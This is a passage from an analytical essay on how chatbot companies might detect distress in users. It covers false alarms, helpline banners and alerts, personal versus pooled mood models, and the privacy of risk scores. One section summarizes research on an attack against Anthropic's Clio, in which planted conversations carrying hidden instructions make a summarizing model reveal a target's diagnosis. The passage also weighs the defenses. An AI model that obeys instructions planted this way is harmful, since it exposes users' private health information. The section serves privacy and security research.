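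Human reviewers can remove many false alarms before a company takes such a step. If they kept 90% of the correct flags and rejected 95% of the wrong ones, the positive predictive value would rise from 12% to 71%. But the detector in the example raises 13.6 million flags a week, and checking them at five minutes each would take over 28,000 full-time reviewers. A company with a small team must therefore use a much higher threshold and accept that it will flag fewer of the people in danger. Reviewers also read the same text as the software, so they too may mistake realistic fiction for a real risk.

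Failing to flag someone can also do harm if others take it to mean the person is safe. Teismann and colleagues point out that patients rated as low risk often get little further help. In a meta-analysis they cite, 44% of the patients who died by suicide were not in the high-risk group. A platform would repeat this mistake if it made its chatbot less careful with unflagged users.

### What companies do now

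OpenAI uses mild responses widely and reserves more intrusive ones for cases that people have checked. ChatGPT suggests breaks during long sessions and shows helpline details, and OpenAI redirects some sensitive conversations to models it considers safer.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional alert for adults. A user names another adult, who must accept the invitation. If software detects that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that raises a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then aims to review the case within an hour. If they agree that it may be serious, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason for concern but no part of the chat. OpenAI acknowledges that an alert may not always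 reflect what the user is going through.

Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may also get an alert after human review. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

Trusted Contact works only for people who set it up beforehand. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that a producer opened a new account and saw no mention of the feature, which wasn't available in voice mode. An OpenAI spokesperson reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told NPR that people who are seriously thinking about suicide often believe they are a burden to others. People who feel that way may be the least likely to name a contact.

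Anthropic runs a small model on Claude.ai conversations to detect possible suicidal thoughts. When it detects them, a banner directs the user to local helplines. The model also flags fiction about suicide, and Anthropic's published protocol includes people asking how to help someone else, so many of the banners appear to people who are in no danger themselves. This is reasonable because a banner is a mild response, and a few of the users who appear to be writing fiction may be writing about themselves.

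Fortune (2025) reports that Character.AI decided to end open-ended chats for everyone under 18 by 25 November 2025, after first limiting them to two hours a day. It also introduced a system to check users' ages. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* describes an earlier measure, a pop-up link to a suicide prevention lifeline that appeared when a conversation touched on self-harm or suicide.

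New York and California now require some of these measures. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to refer those users to crisis services. California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have and publish a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide. The protocol must include referrals to crisis services. From July 2027, operators must also report how many referrals they made in the previous year. That number will be hard to interpret, because it can rise when a company finds more people in danger or when it raises more false alarms.

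### What the companies have measured

The companies' published results mostly measure how well the chatbot replies, not how many people in danger the detectors miss. OpenAI estimated that a 2025 update to GPT-5 reduced the rate of undesirable replies by 65% in real conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% in those involving emotional reliance. These estimates rely on OpenAI's own definitions of a good reply and probably leave out conversations its software failed to recognize as sensitive.

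In a more independent assessment, clinicians compared replies to difficult conversations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. They agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so what counts as a good reply is somewhat uncertain. On OpenAI's automated test of over 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the new model met the company's standard in 91% of cases, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to cause mistakes, so the 9% failure rate doesn't apply to ordinary use.

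Long conversations have been a particular weakness. When Anthropic tested its late-2025 models on single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, they responded appropriately about 99% of the time. In longer simulated conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 78%, compared with 56% for the older Opus 4.1. These tests left out the standing instructions that Claude normally receives on Claude.ai, so they don't measure the whole product.

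Warning signs can also be spread across several chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes about earlier signs of danger, which the company keeps for a limited time and uses only when a serious concern arises. In tests with several conversations, safe replies in suicide and self-harm cases increased by 39%. OpenAI gave no starting rate, so we can't tell how many replies were still unsafe. The share of safe replies could have risen from 50% to about 70%, or from 70% to about 97%.

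None of these figures measures whether users were better off afterwards. To find out, a company would have to ask people who saw a helpline banner whether they called and how they are doing now.

### Helping flagged users or changing the product for everyone

A company can avoid many false alarms by changing the product for everyone. In the 1980s, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued that many people at low risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few at high risk, so a small improvement for everyone may prevent more cases than intensive help for those at high risk.

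If 1% of 1.2 billion users had a 5% chance of serious harm over a year and everyone else had a 0.2% chance, the high-risk group would produce 600,000 cases and the rest about 2.4 million. A company that found every high-risk user and halved their risk would prevent 300,000 cases. A design change that cut everyone's risk by a fifth would prevent nearly 600,000 without flagging anyone.

These numbers are invented, and different ones could favour targeting. If the high-risk 1% had a 50% chance of harm, halving their risk would prevent 3 million cases, compared with about 1.7 million for the design change. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for chatbots. Emotional use of ChatGPT is concentrated in a small group, which favours targeting, but it isn't clear that harm is concentrated in the same people.

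Spittal and colleagues recommend that hospitals assess the needs of every patient who has harmed themselves, treat the causes that can be changed and offer follow-up care that has been shown to work, rather than sorting patients by risk. This is practical because the group is small and about 16% of them will be treated for self-harm again within a year. A chatbot company couldn't offer the same care to over a billion people, but it can train the chatbot to encourage every user to keep up with friends. If a user doesn't need that encouragement, the only harm is one slightly odd reply.

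Design changes can do harm too. Morrin and colleagues question abruptly ending a conversation when suicide comes up, which they compare to a therapist walking out. Research on psychotherapy and crisis lines suggests that a sudden ending can leave people worse off, although Morrin and colleagues accept that this doesn't prove any particular chatbot rule harmful. Character.AI's ban applies to teenagers who were enjoying harmless stories as well as to those in trouble. It depends on identifying who is under 18, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports questions about how the company will verify ages.

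Even when targeting makes sense, the people at highest risk may not be the ones a response would help. Suppose 40 of 100 severely depressed users will get worse over the next month whether or not they see break reminders. Suppose also that among 100 less depressed users who stay up late chatting, the reminders reduce the number who get worse from 10 to 5. A platform that targets users by predicted risk would send the reminders to the first group and prevent no cases, when sending them to the second group would have prevented five.

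Randomly varying the break reminders, as suggested earlier, would show which users they help. Doing the same with a helpline banner would be hard to defend, because it means withholding the banner from people who may be suicidal. But software usually shows a banner only to users who score above a threshold, and those just above it should be very similar to those just below. If the company asked both groups a few weeks later how they were doing, a difference between them would be good evidence of the banner's effect on users near the threshold. It would be much weaker evidence of the effect on users with the highest scores.

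## Would a model built for each chatbot user work better?

A model fitted to one user would probably estimate her usual mood better than a pooled model, but only if she kept telling the company how she felt. Most users never do this, so for almost everyone the realistic choice is between a pooled model and a hybrid. A company could also watch for changes in a user's habits, use data from similar users, or have a language model read her history.

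### What a personal model needs

A personal model of mood needs repeated reports of how the user feels, a chatbot usage log for the same days, and variation in both. If Joan, the night bus driver, gave the same rating every evening, or always chatted for exactly forty minutes, no method could estimate how her mood was related to her chatting.

Users' reports of their wellbeing are the scarcest data for such a model, even in research. Sehgal and colleagues asked their ChatGPT users about depression once, and Zhang and colleagues measured wellbeing on Character.AI twice, a year apart. A company may have thousands of messages from a heavy user but no mood ratings.

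Many people also use a chatbot too little to train a model on their data alone. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly 95% of users in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, had only one conversation. Just 837 of 2.6 million users had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. WildChat identifies people by internet address, so someone whose address changes counts as several people. The true share of regular users must therefore be higher.

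*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) used better data, from about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. Over six months, individual users' habits barely changed. For example, their messages became only 6% to 10% more complex. Changes across the whole user base were about three times as large, mostly because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. This stability in individual users is good for a personal model, since habits it learned in May will probably still hold in July. But comparing a user with this month's average user can be misleading, because the average may have moved while she stayed the same.

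*Using machine learning with intensive longitudinal data to predict depression*, a study of medical interns, gives some idea of how many mood reports a model needs. Two weeks of daily ratings predicted depression three months later with reasonable accuracy, and more than about seven weeks added little. Interns who skipped many ratings needed about five weeks to reach similar accuracy. Predicting suicidal thoughts took seven or eight weeks of data, and the predictions stayed poor for interns who answered irregularly. These forecasts used mood ratings, so a model that has to infer mood from a chatbot log would probably need more weeks of data.

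### How partial pooling works

A hybrid model can estimate a user's usual mood by *partial pooling*, which mixes her own average with the group's:

estimate = *w* × own average + (1 − *w*) × group average

The weight *w* depends on how far off each average is likely to be. The group average is wrong by however much she differs from other people, and the typical square of that difference is τ², the variance between people. Her own average is wrong because her mood goes up and down and she has reported only some of it. Its typical squared error is σ²/*n*, where σ² is the variance within a person and *n* is the number of reports. The best mixture weights each average by one divided by its squared error, which works out as

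*w* = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²/*n*)

Suppose people rate their distress from 0 to 20, the group average is 6, τ² is 1 and σ² is 9. Joan's ratings average 8, and for simplicity, that average stays the same as she adds more.

| Joan's reports | *w* | Estimate for Joan | Squared error of own average | Squared error of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 6.5 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 7.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
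| 36 | 0.80 | 7.6 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 81 | 0.90 | 7.8 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The group average has a squared error of 1 regardless of the number of reports. After three reports, it is more accurate for a typical user than her own average, and the mixture is more accurate than either. After 81 reports, the mixture is only slightly more accurate than her own average.

The formula treats reports as independent, but one bad day often follows another. If reports from neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.3, Joan would have to submit about 17 daily reports to provide as much information as nine independent ones.

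The weight can also rise much faster than in this example. *Forecasting the Onset of Depression With Limited Baseline Data Only* (Schat, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2024) used data from 145 healthy people who rated their negative feelings ten times a day for two weeks. Their usual levels differed a lot, and averaging each day's ten ratings removed much of the noise. With the variances estimated in that paper, *w* is already about 0.9 after two days.

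From five days on, people's own averages were slightly more accurate than the partially pooled ones. When the group data came from five earlier studies, this happened after only three days, because people in those studies had felt better on average and their data pulled the estimates towards the wrong level. The comparison was a little unfair to partial pooling, because the researchers calculated each person's "true" average from the same 14 days that supplied the early reports. Partial pooling was more useful for estimating how much a person's mood varies from day to day, where it cut the squared error by more than half after two days.

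### Why a slope takes longer than an average

Knowing Joan's usual mood doesn't show whether long conversations go with worse evenings for her. For that, a model needs her personal slope. The weight for a slope has the same form:

*w* = *t*² ÷ (*t*² + σ²/(*n* × *s*²))

Here *t* is how much people's slopes typically differ and *s* is how much Joan's use varies from day to day. Suppose her use typically varies by 30 minutes and people's slopes differ by 0.3 points per 30 minutes. With σ² still at 9, *w* reaches 0.5 after 100 reports and 0.8 after 400. For her average, it reaches 0.5 after nine reports. If her use varied by only 15 minutes, estimating her slope equally well would take four times as many reports.

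These figures are invented, but a difference of 0.3 points against daily swings of 3 points corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1, which is realistic for media use and mood. A personal model with separate slopes for time of day, message length and twenty other measures has the same problem with each slope. This helps explain why, in the studies of phones and mood diaries, personal models predicted people's usual level well but often failed to predict their better and worse days.

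A hybrid model avoids the worst errors by keeping a user's slope close to the group's until she has given enough reports. Chen, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Idiographic Personality Gaussian Process for Psychological Assessment*, tested one on ten simulated people who answered 20 questions on 30 occasions. The hybrid predicted 94% of the held-out answers correctly, compared with 92% for a version without the shared part and 79% for one without the personal part. But the hybrid was expected to do best, because the researchers had generated the answers from a shared pattern plus personal deviations, which is what the hybrid assumes.

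### Borrowing from similar users

A model can pull each user's estimates towards those of similar users instead of towards a single average for everyone. The simplest way is to sort users into clusters and fit one model per cluster. *OAK-Mind* (2026) describes earlier research that grouped people by how their movements related to their depressive symptoms.

A new chatbot user is hard to place in such a cluster because the company would again need her mood reports to know how her use relates to her mood. It could group users by their logs alone, but then a woman who chats for three hours a day to write her novel might share a cluster with a man who chats as long because he has nobody else to talk to.

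Hang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Forecasts of Suicide Attempts for Patients with Little Data*, suspect that patients differ by degree rather than falling into distinct groups. They found that one model for all patients forecast suicide attempts poorly. A separate model for each patient did better, but overfitted to chance patterns when the patient had little data. The researchers warn that their results don't show how well the models would forecast in practice, because they chose patients by outcome and didn't test on later data.

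Yacoby, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test in *Latent Similarity Gaussian Processes*. The researchers asked 497 patients about their mood and suicidal thoughts six times a day for three months. The patients returned 76,798 surveys, about 155 each, which is less than a third of those sent. The models used each survey to predict whether the patient would attempt suicide, or go to a psychiatric hospital to prevent an attempt, within the next seven days.

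The new model learns from the data where to place each patient on a kind of map. The closer two patients are, the more information the model shares between them. It becomes a pooled model if all the patients are at the same point, and a set of personal models if they are all very far apart.

It ranked the weeks in each patient's record by risk more accurately than the pooled, personal and ordinary hybrid models did. Its largest gains were for patients whose first suicidal crisis came after the training period. Personal models did no better than chance for these patients, because a model can't learn what precedes a crisis from a record that contains none. An ordinary hybrid relies on the average patient's pattern, which may not match theirs.

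This is the best evidence here for a hybrid, and it concerns a rare and serious harm. But 82% of the patients had no crisis, so the comparison of weeks within a patient's record could include at most 91 patients. Giving every patient the same base rate was among the best methods on a different measure, which scores how well the predicted probabilities fit the outcomes. The models also used the patients' own reports of suicidal urges, which a chatbot log may not contain.

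Yacoby and colleagues also found that a standard method for fitting such models can place all the patients close together on the map, even when they differ. A company could therefore believe it had a hybrid model when it was actually using a pooled one.

### Alerts when a user's habits change

A company can also learn a user's normal habits from usage logs and raise an alert when they change, without needing mood reports. Factories use the same idea, called statistical process control, to notice when a machine starts to drift.

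The usual version keeps a running score, which moves a tenth of the way towards each new day's value:

today's score = 0.1 × today's value + 0.9 × yesterday's score

It raises an alert when the score exceeds a limit:

limit = usual average + 2.4 × usual daily spread × √(0.1 ÷ 1.9)

This puts the limit about 0.55 standard deviations above the average. If Joan chats for an average of 40 minutes a day, with a standard deviation of 20, her limit is 51 minutes. When her use jumps to two hours a day in May, her score rises from 40 to 48 on the first day and to 55 on the second, which triggers an alert. If her use rises only to an hour, the alert comes on the eighth day. A single long evening has little effect unless it is very long.

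Psychologists have mostly tested person-specific models on mood reports. *Recurrence of depression can be foreseen by monitoring mental states* (2023) followed 41 people who had recovered from depression and were coming off antidepressants. They answered questions five times a day for four months, and 22 relapsed. A rise in worry and negative thoughts about oneself triggered an alert for 18 of the 22 before the relapse, usually at least a month ahead. It also triggered an alert for 8 of the 19 who stayed well. Monitoring stress, irritation and restlessness produced fewer false alarms (2 of 19) but detected only 10 of the 22 relapses.

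More than half of this group relapsed, which made the alerts look reliable. If only 5% of the people monitored were about to become depressed, and the error rates stayed the same, about 9% of the alerts for worry and 19% of those for stress would be right.

With these settings, a person whose mood hasn't changed should get a false alarm about once every 370 days. A company that monitored 100 million daily users would then raise some 270,000 false alarms a day, and more if it monitored several habits separately. The real rate is uncertain. One alarm in 370 days implies that about 8% of people whose mood hasn't changed would get a false alarm within a month, but in Schat and colleagues' simulation 46% did, even with limits based on their true averages. There may be an error in the simulation or the published table.

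Even a correct alert shows only that something has changed. Joan's two hours could be due to grief, a new hobby or a course she is taking. In *Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context*, Schreuder, Schat and Ceulemans (2026) tried to reduce this problem by adjusting for weekends and bad events. In simulated mood data, the adjustment made correct alerts arrive up to 16 days earlier when events had a strong effect, but false alarms became more frequent when event records contained mistakes. A chatbot company would have to identify events from conversations, and could mistake a fictional character's bereavement for the user's own. In real data from one man who relapsed, the adjustment made little difference for ten of the twelve feelings the researchers monitored.

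The method also assumes that the user was well while it was learning the user's habits. Schat and colleagues recommend at least 50 days of data from a stable, healthy period. Someone who starts using a companion app because he is depressed will have a depressed baseline, so he won't trigger an alert by staying depressed. If the system also looks for falls in use, he might trigger one by recovering, going out more and using the app less.

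Because these alerts detect change rather than harm, they are best suited to mild responses. Sehgal and colleagues suggest pointing users to support only when they disclose much more than they usually do. This would avoid showing the same message every night to people who always talk openly about their feelings.

### Having a language model read one user's history

A language model can apply what it learned from millions of people's writing to one person's record. For example, its training may have linked poor sleep and cancelled plans to depression, and a user's history may show that she has only recently started cancelling plans. This approach needs far less of her data than fitting a new model for her. GPT-4's ratings of adolescents' written answers tracked their moods about as well as models built for each adolescent.

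However, long histories are difficult to use. *BALMS* (2026), a benchmark based on months of phone and wearable data, includes several ways of handling them. One gives the model a summary of recent days, another lets it search the full record with code, and a third retrieves the three past days most similar to the current one.

How much a person's history helps a model seems to depend on what the model is shown. *Before You Say It* (2026) had a language model predict what people would say in everyday situations, and a second language model scored the predictions. The average score was 0.60 when the first model had a set of behavioural patterns drawn from the person's past, 0.50 when it had the whole history and 0.46 when it had no history. Its predictions also improved as the record grew, but only when it used the patterns. A personal history can therefore help a model predict what someone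 will say, but predicting their wellbeing is a different task.

The tests on wellbeing are less convincing. *Behavioral Indicators of Loneliness* (2025) reports that a language model predicted students' loneliness scores from phone data better when given one example from the same student. If that example included the student's earlier score, the model could have done well just by repeating it.

*A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning* (2026) used phone data to forecast which of four levels of symptom severity a student would have. With no examples, a language model put everyone in the "normal" group and was right 55% of the time. A version given a recent example was right only 52% of the time but found some of the students with symptoms, including 26% of the severe cases. The models also did better with each user's own statistics than with the whole population's. That is encouraging,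 but the models still miss too many severe cases to be close to useful.

### New users, updates and silence

New users are a problem for every personal method. *Retrieval-Augmented Personalization with Foundation Models for Wearable Stress Detection* (2026) tested a stress detector that looks up similar moments in earlier recordings. When the detector could use only other people's recordings, it did worse than one with no personalization. In another test, it could also use the wearer's own recordings as they built up. The share of moments it took from other people fell from 100% to about 30%, but rose back to about 70% when the experiment first moved to a new phase. Similarly, after a new job or a divorce, a chatbot user's model could have years of her data but little that resembles her present life.

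Updates to the chatbot can change many users' logs at once. Karnam and colleagues studied the ChatGPT histories of 300 regular users. After OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the share who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once a month rose from around 40% to nearly 70%, though companion messages rose from 6% to only about 9% of a typical participant's use. Hicke and Tomlinson found stable habits, but they looked at broader features, such as the type of task, and their data ended in September 2024.

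A company could reduce the problem by subtracting the average change among similar users in the week after an update from each user's own change. If everyone's conversations got 20% longer, a 20% increase for one user isn't unusual. But this removes only the part of the change that users share. If an update makes the chatbot warmer and only lonely users talk to it more, the company still can't tell whether they are getting lonelier or just responding to the update.

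A user's silence is also ambiguous. She may have stopped chatting because she is too depressed to type, has switched to a rival service, or has made friends. In the abstention trial, giving up AI for two weeks slightly reduced loneliness, so a missing user is not necessarily unwell. A personal model trained only on days when she chatted provides no information about these cases.

The chatbot's replies also affect what users write. If a chatbot starts asking people how they feel, more of them will mention feeling bad, even if nobody feels any worse. The user and the chatbot adapt to each other, so it is hard to tell which of them caused a change, or whether something else affected both. *Understanding Opportunities and Risks of Synthetic Relationships* (Ventura and Köbis, 2024) calls this the reflection problem. In Karnam and colleagues' data, the share of ChatGPT's messages with humanlike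 language, such as expressions of feeling, rose from about 30% to 60%, while users' tendency to treat it as human stayed roughly constant.

The problem grows if the company acts on the model's predictions. Suppose a personal model flags Joan and the chatbot responds by being more supportive. She may then talk about her sister more often, which the model may classify as a further decline.

### A study that could settle the question

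Researchers could test all these approaches on the same people, using existing studies of depression as a template. *Building an Early Warning System for Depression* describes WARN-D, which follows around 2,000 students for two years. For the first three months, the students wear smartwatches and answer questions four times a day. For the next 21 months, they report on their mental health every three months. *Links between self-monitoring data collected through smartphones and smartwatches* describes a one-year study of patients with depression that will analyse the data both with multilevel models and separately for each person.

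A chatbot version could recruit 2,000 consenting users, including light users and people from more than one service. The sample should be varied because, as *OAK-Mind* notes, predictions of depression from location data were much less accurate in a large, diverse sample than in a smaller group of students. For 16 weeks, participants would share their logs, answer a short question about mood and loneliness every evening, and complete a PHQ-8 every two weeks. With the numbers used earlier, eight weeks of answers would give a weight of 0.86 to a person's own average but only 0.36 to her own slope. A smaller group should therefore continue for a year, which would raise the weight for the slope to 0.78.

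The researchers would set aside 400 people and train the models on the other 1,600, using only the first eight weeks. They would then run two tests:

- *Later weeks.* The models predict the last eight weeks of mood for the 1,600 from their logs alone, with no new mood reports. This is the situation of a company whose users have stopped answering questions.
- *New people.* The models predict the mood of the other 400, first with no reports from them and then after 3, 9 and 36 reports.

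The same tests would apply to the pooled, hybrid and personal models and to a language model that reads each user's history. Every model would have to beat two simple guesses, the person's average and most recent report. These guesses can be hard to beat. *The Dynamics of Mood in Bipolar Disorder* describes a study of weekly depression scores in which assuming no change from the last score did better than more sophisticated methods, and predicting the person's average did better still in about half of the cases.

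The researchers would score each person separately, so that a model couldn't score well just by identifying who is usually unhappy. They should also give each personal model someone else's history, a control used in *Before You Say It*. If the predictions are just as good, the person's own history isn't improving them.

If the hybrid predicted mood in the later weeks better than each person's average did, a company could ask users about their mood for two months and then rely mainly on their logs. If only the personal models did so, the company would need much more data from each user. If no model did, the logs would add little to asking people how they feel, at least for tracking mood. Serious decline needs its own analysis, because most participants would have no such episode for a personal model to learn from. The fortnightly PHQ-8 scores would show whether the pooled and hybrid models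 could forecast it.

Ventura and Köbis propose dealing with the reflection problem by changing the AI's behaviour on a randomized schedule, so that different groups get each change at different times. If a group's logs change in the week its chatbot does, but its mood reports stay the same, the chatbot has altered the signal and not the users' wellbeing. If the mood reports change too, the chatbot's new behaviour has probably affected the users.

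People who stop chatting or answering may be the ones getting worse, so the researchers should phone them and, with their permission, check for hospital admissions. Morrin and colleagues recommend linking donated conversations to health records with the patient's consent.

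## What does modelling each user cost in privacy?

OpenAI can announce that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of heightened attachment without revealing whether any particular user is one of them. But a risk score for one user reveals information about that person's mental health to anyone who sees it, and a more accurate score reveals more.

Pooled and personal models both produce such a score, but a personal model also needs Joan's mood reports and months of her history, so the company has to keep more information about her for longer.

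### Studying users without singling anyone out

Anthropic built Clio to study how people use its chatbot, Claude, without anyone reading their conversations (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). A language model first summarises one aspect of each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details. Software then groups similar summaries into clusters and discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. A model writes a short description of each remaining cluster, and another check removes descriptions that contain private information. Analysts see only these descriptions and counts. In a test on 5,000 conversations, no private information reached the final clusters.

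Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that three outside groups have used the tool, since renamed Anthropic Insights, on about 250,000 conversations each. A team at Oxford studied how people feel while using Claude, and its early results suggest that people are more positive in conversations where Claude is warm. A company could learn something about wellbeing from this, but not whether Claude's warmth or the person's positive mood came first, or whose mood fell over the following month.

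Anthropic promises that Clio never analyses any specific individual's behaviour. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) adds that each study draws its own random sample, and that the company would revisit its privacy analysis if it supported research that followed users over time. Researchers have to follow a person over time to find out when that person's wellbeing gets worse.

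The appendix also lists three criteria that data must meet to count as anonymous, taken from draft guidelines by the European Data Protection Board. No record may be unique to one person, it must be impossible to match the data to a person's other records, and the data must not support a specific, meaningful conclusion about an individual. A useful risk score cannot meet the third criterion, because its purpose is to support such a conclusion.

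Hiding people in groups also makes rare harms harder to detect. If a cluster needs at least 50 conversations and the sample has 250,000, the tool will drop any pattern that appears in fewer than one conversation in 5,000. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially, which will protect users better but make unusual problems harder to see.

OpenAI's study of emotional use kept more information about individuals. Phang and colleagues attached the software's labels to internal user identifiers so they could follow people over time, and linked survey answers to the same identifiers. They did not store the conversations for the study or use the identifiers to add other information about the users.

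The study recorded how often each account's owner seemed lonely or dependent, and someone with access to both that record and the account details could identify the owner. OpenAI presents having no human read the messages as a privacy protection, and it does protect users from strangers reading what they wrote, but it doesn't prevent this identification.

### Can an attacker get around the crowd?

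In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested an attack on Clio. The attacker knows a person's age, sex and one symptom, and wants to learn the diagnosis. If a cluster needs 50 conversations, the attacker submits 49 copies of a chat that mentions the known details and contains hidden instructions for Clio's models. Clio groups the copies with the target's real conversation, reaching the required 50. The hidden instructions then make the summarizing model reveal the target's diagnosis.

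The researchers tested the attack on invented medical conversations mixed with real public ones. They correctly identified the illness in up to 65% of cases, and when the attack appeared to have worked, its answer was almost always right.

However, the researchers attacked a copy of Clio that they ran themselves. Anthropic takes a random sample of conversations and reveals the sampling dates only afterwards. If it sampled one conversation in 1,000, an attacker would have to plant about 49,000 copies to get 49 into the sample, and the target's conversation would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being included. Anthropic considers the attack possible but far too difficult for the reward.

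Anthropic also arranged an outside audit, in which specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying and failing to identify users from the published results. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider people who plant conversations. A dishonest researcher who knew a study's design in advance would also find it easier to identify users than a stranger would. Anthropic's protections seem good enough for broad studies of usage, but they depend on guesses about what attackers can do.

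### How differential privacy protects a statistic

Differential privacy instead gives a mathematical guarantee of privacy. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) at Google used it to build Urania, a tool like Clio. (Peter Kairouz worked on both Urania and the attack on Clio.) A later study of requests for AI images, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, used Urania on real users' prompts.

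A method is differentially private if including one person's data barely changes the chance of any result:

chance of a result with Joan's data ≤ *e*^ε × chance of that result without her data

The same must hold with the two sides swapped. The constant *e* is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is a number the designers choose. A smaller ε gives Joan more protection.

Designers usually meet this condition by adding random noise. Suppose a company wants to publish how many users show heightened attachment, and the true count is about 1.8 million. With ε at 0.1, a standard method would typically change the count by about 10. Joan's data can change it by only 1, so the noise hides her contribution, and an error of 10 in 1.8 million doesn't matter.

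Researchers can also train a pooled model with differential privacy, which makes it hard to tell whose questionnaires they used. But this doesn't hide what the model predicts about a user, even one who never took part in the research.

### Why the same method can't hide an accurate flag

To protect Joan's own result, a company would have to add noise to it before anyone saw it. This is called *local* differential privacy. It limits how much an observer can learn about her from the result, which is easiest to express in odds, meaning the probability that she is distressed divided by the probability that she isn't:

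odds after seeing the result ≤ *e*^ε × odds before

*Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) proves an equivalent limit on an observer's probability for differential privacy in general. *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (2026) gives the matching rule for tests, which for a distress flag becomes

sensitivity ≤ *e*^ε × (1 − specificity)

The detector imagined earlier had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, so a flag multiplies the odds of distress by 0.90 ÷ 0.01 = 90. The rule then holds only if *e*^ε is at least 90, which means ε is at least ln 90, or about 4.5.

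The table shows what smaller values of ε would allow if the detector still flagged 1% of unaffected users. The last two columns give the highest probability an observer could reach after seeing a flag.

| ε | Odds rise by at most | Highest possible sensitivity | Probability, if 25.5% of users are affected | Probability, if 0.15% are affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% | 48% | 0.4% |
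| 2 | 7.4 times | 7.4% | 72% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 20 times | 20% | 87% | 2.9% |
| 4.5 | 90 times | 90% | 97% | 12% |

At ε = 1, Joan has some protection, but the detector misses over 97% of the people it is meant to find. At ε = 4.5, it finds most of them, and an observer who sees a flag for a common condition such as depression can be nearly certain that the person has it. A flag for a rare condition is usually wrong, so it reveals less. That may not help Joan if an employer sees the flag and assumes it is right.

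The 4.5 is only a minimum. An ordinary detector always gives the same answer for the same log, so it doesn't satisfy local differential privacy for any ε.

Noisy individual reports can still produce an accurate statistic. Suppose every user's phone had a perfect distress detector but reported the right answer only 73% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise, which corresponds to ε = 1. With 1.2 billion users, a company could correct for the errors and estimate the 0.15% to within about 0.005 percentage points. But if it contacted everyone whose phone reported distress, only about one in 250 of those people would be in distress.

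Tracking someone over time makes the conflict worse, because the privacy losses from separate reports add up. Keeping the total ε at 4.5 over a year of weekly flags would limit each flag to an ε of about 0.09. A detector that flagged 1% of unaffected users could then flag at most 1.1% of affected ones.

A better algorithm cannot remove this conflict for someone who sees the flag. A company can still limit who sees the flag, how long it exists and what else those people can learn from the log.

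### What one conversation can reveal

The privacy problem remains even if a company decides not to calculate scores. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a language model could work out from a single conversation about mental health.

The researchers took 240 profiles from a US health survey, with equal numbers of people in low, moderate and serious distress. Claude played each person and talked to a chatbot run by GPT-5.4, which couldn't see the profile. The researchers told Claude to treat personal details as private and not volunteer them. GPT-5.4 then read each finished conversation and tried to work out 21 facts about the person, such as age, occupation and history of counselling, with up to three guesses for each.

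The model's first guesses recovered 33% of a profile on average, or about seven of the 21 facts. Counting all three guesses raised this to 41%. In the worst case, the model correctly identified 15 facts about a 43-year-old married mother who worked in a hospital and had anxiety and depression.

Some of the figures for three guesses are less impressive than they look. The distress scale had only three levels, so three guesses always included the right one whenever the model tried. Its first guess about distress was right 65% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing, which is clearly better than chance but far from a diagnosis. Other sensitive facts were easier to recover. The model's first guess about a person's past or current mental health conditions was right in 92.5% of all conversations, and the researchers found at least one sensitive fact exposed in 239 of the 240 conversations.

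But the invented users revealed more about their mental health than real people would. The model found evidence of how depressed someone was in 86% of the invented conversations, compared with 27% of real counselling transcripts. It found evidence of age less often in the invented conversations, in 47% of them compared with 88% of the real ones. The number of facts was almost the same, about nine in each.

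The study is therefore better evidence of how much a conversation reveals overall than of how often it reveals depression. Removing names from a log isn't enough to make it anonymous, because a person's age, job, family and illness may together identify them.

Reading logs in this way is also cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation. Anyone who obtains a log could use a model to look for signs of depression at a similar price. A stored score makes this a little easier, but most of the privacy risk comes from keeping the conversations.

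### What European law restricts

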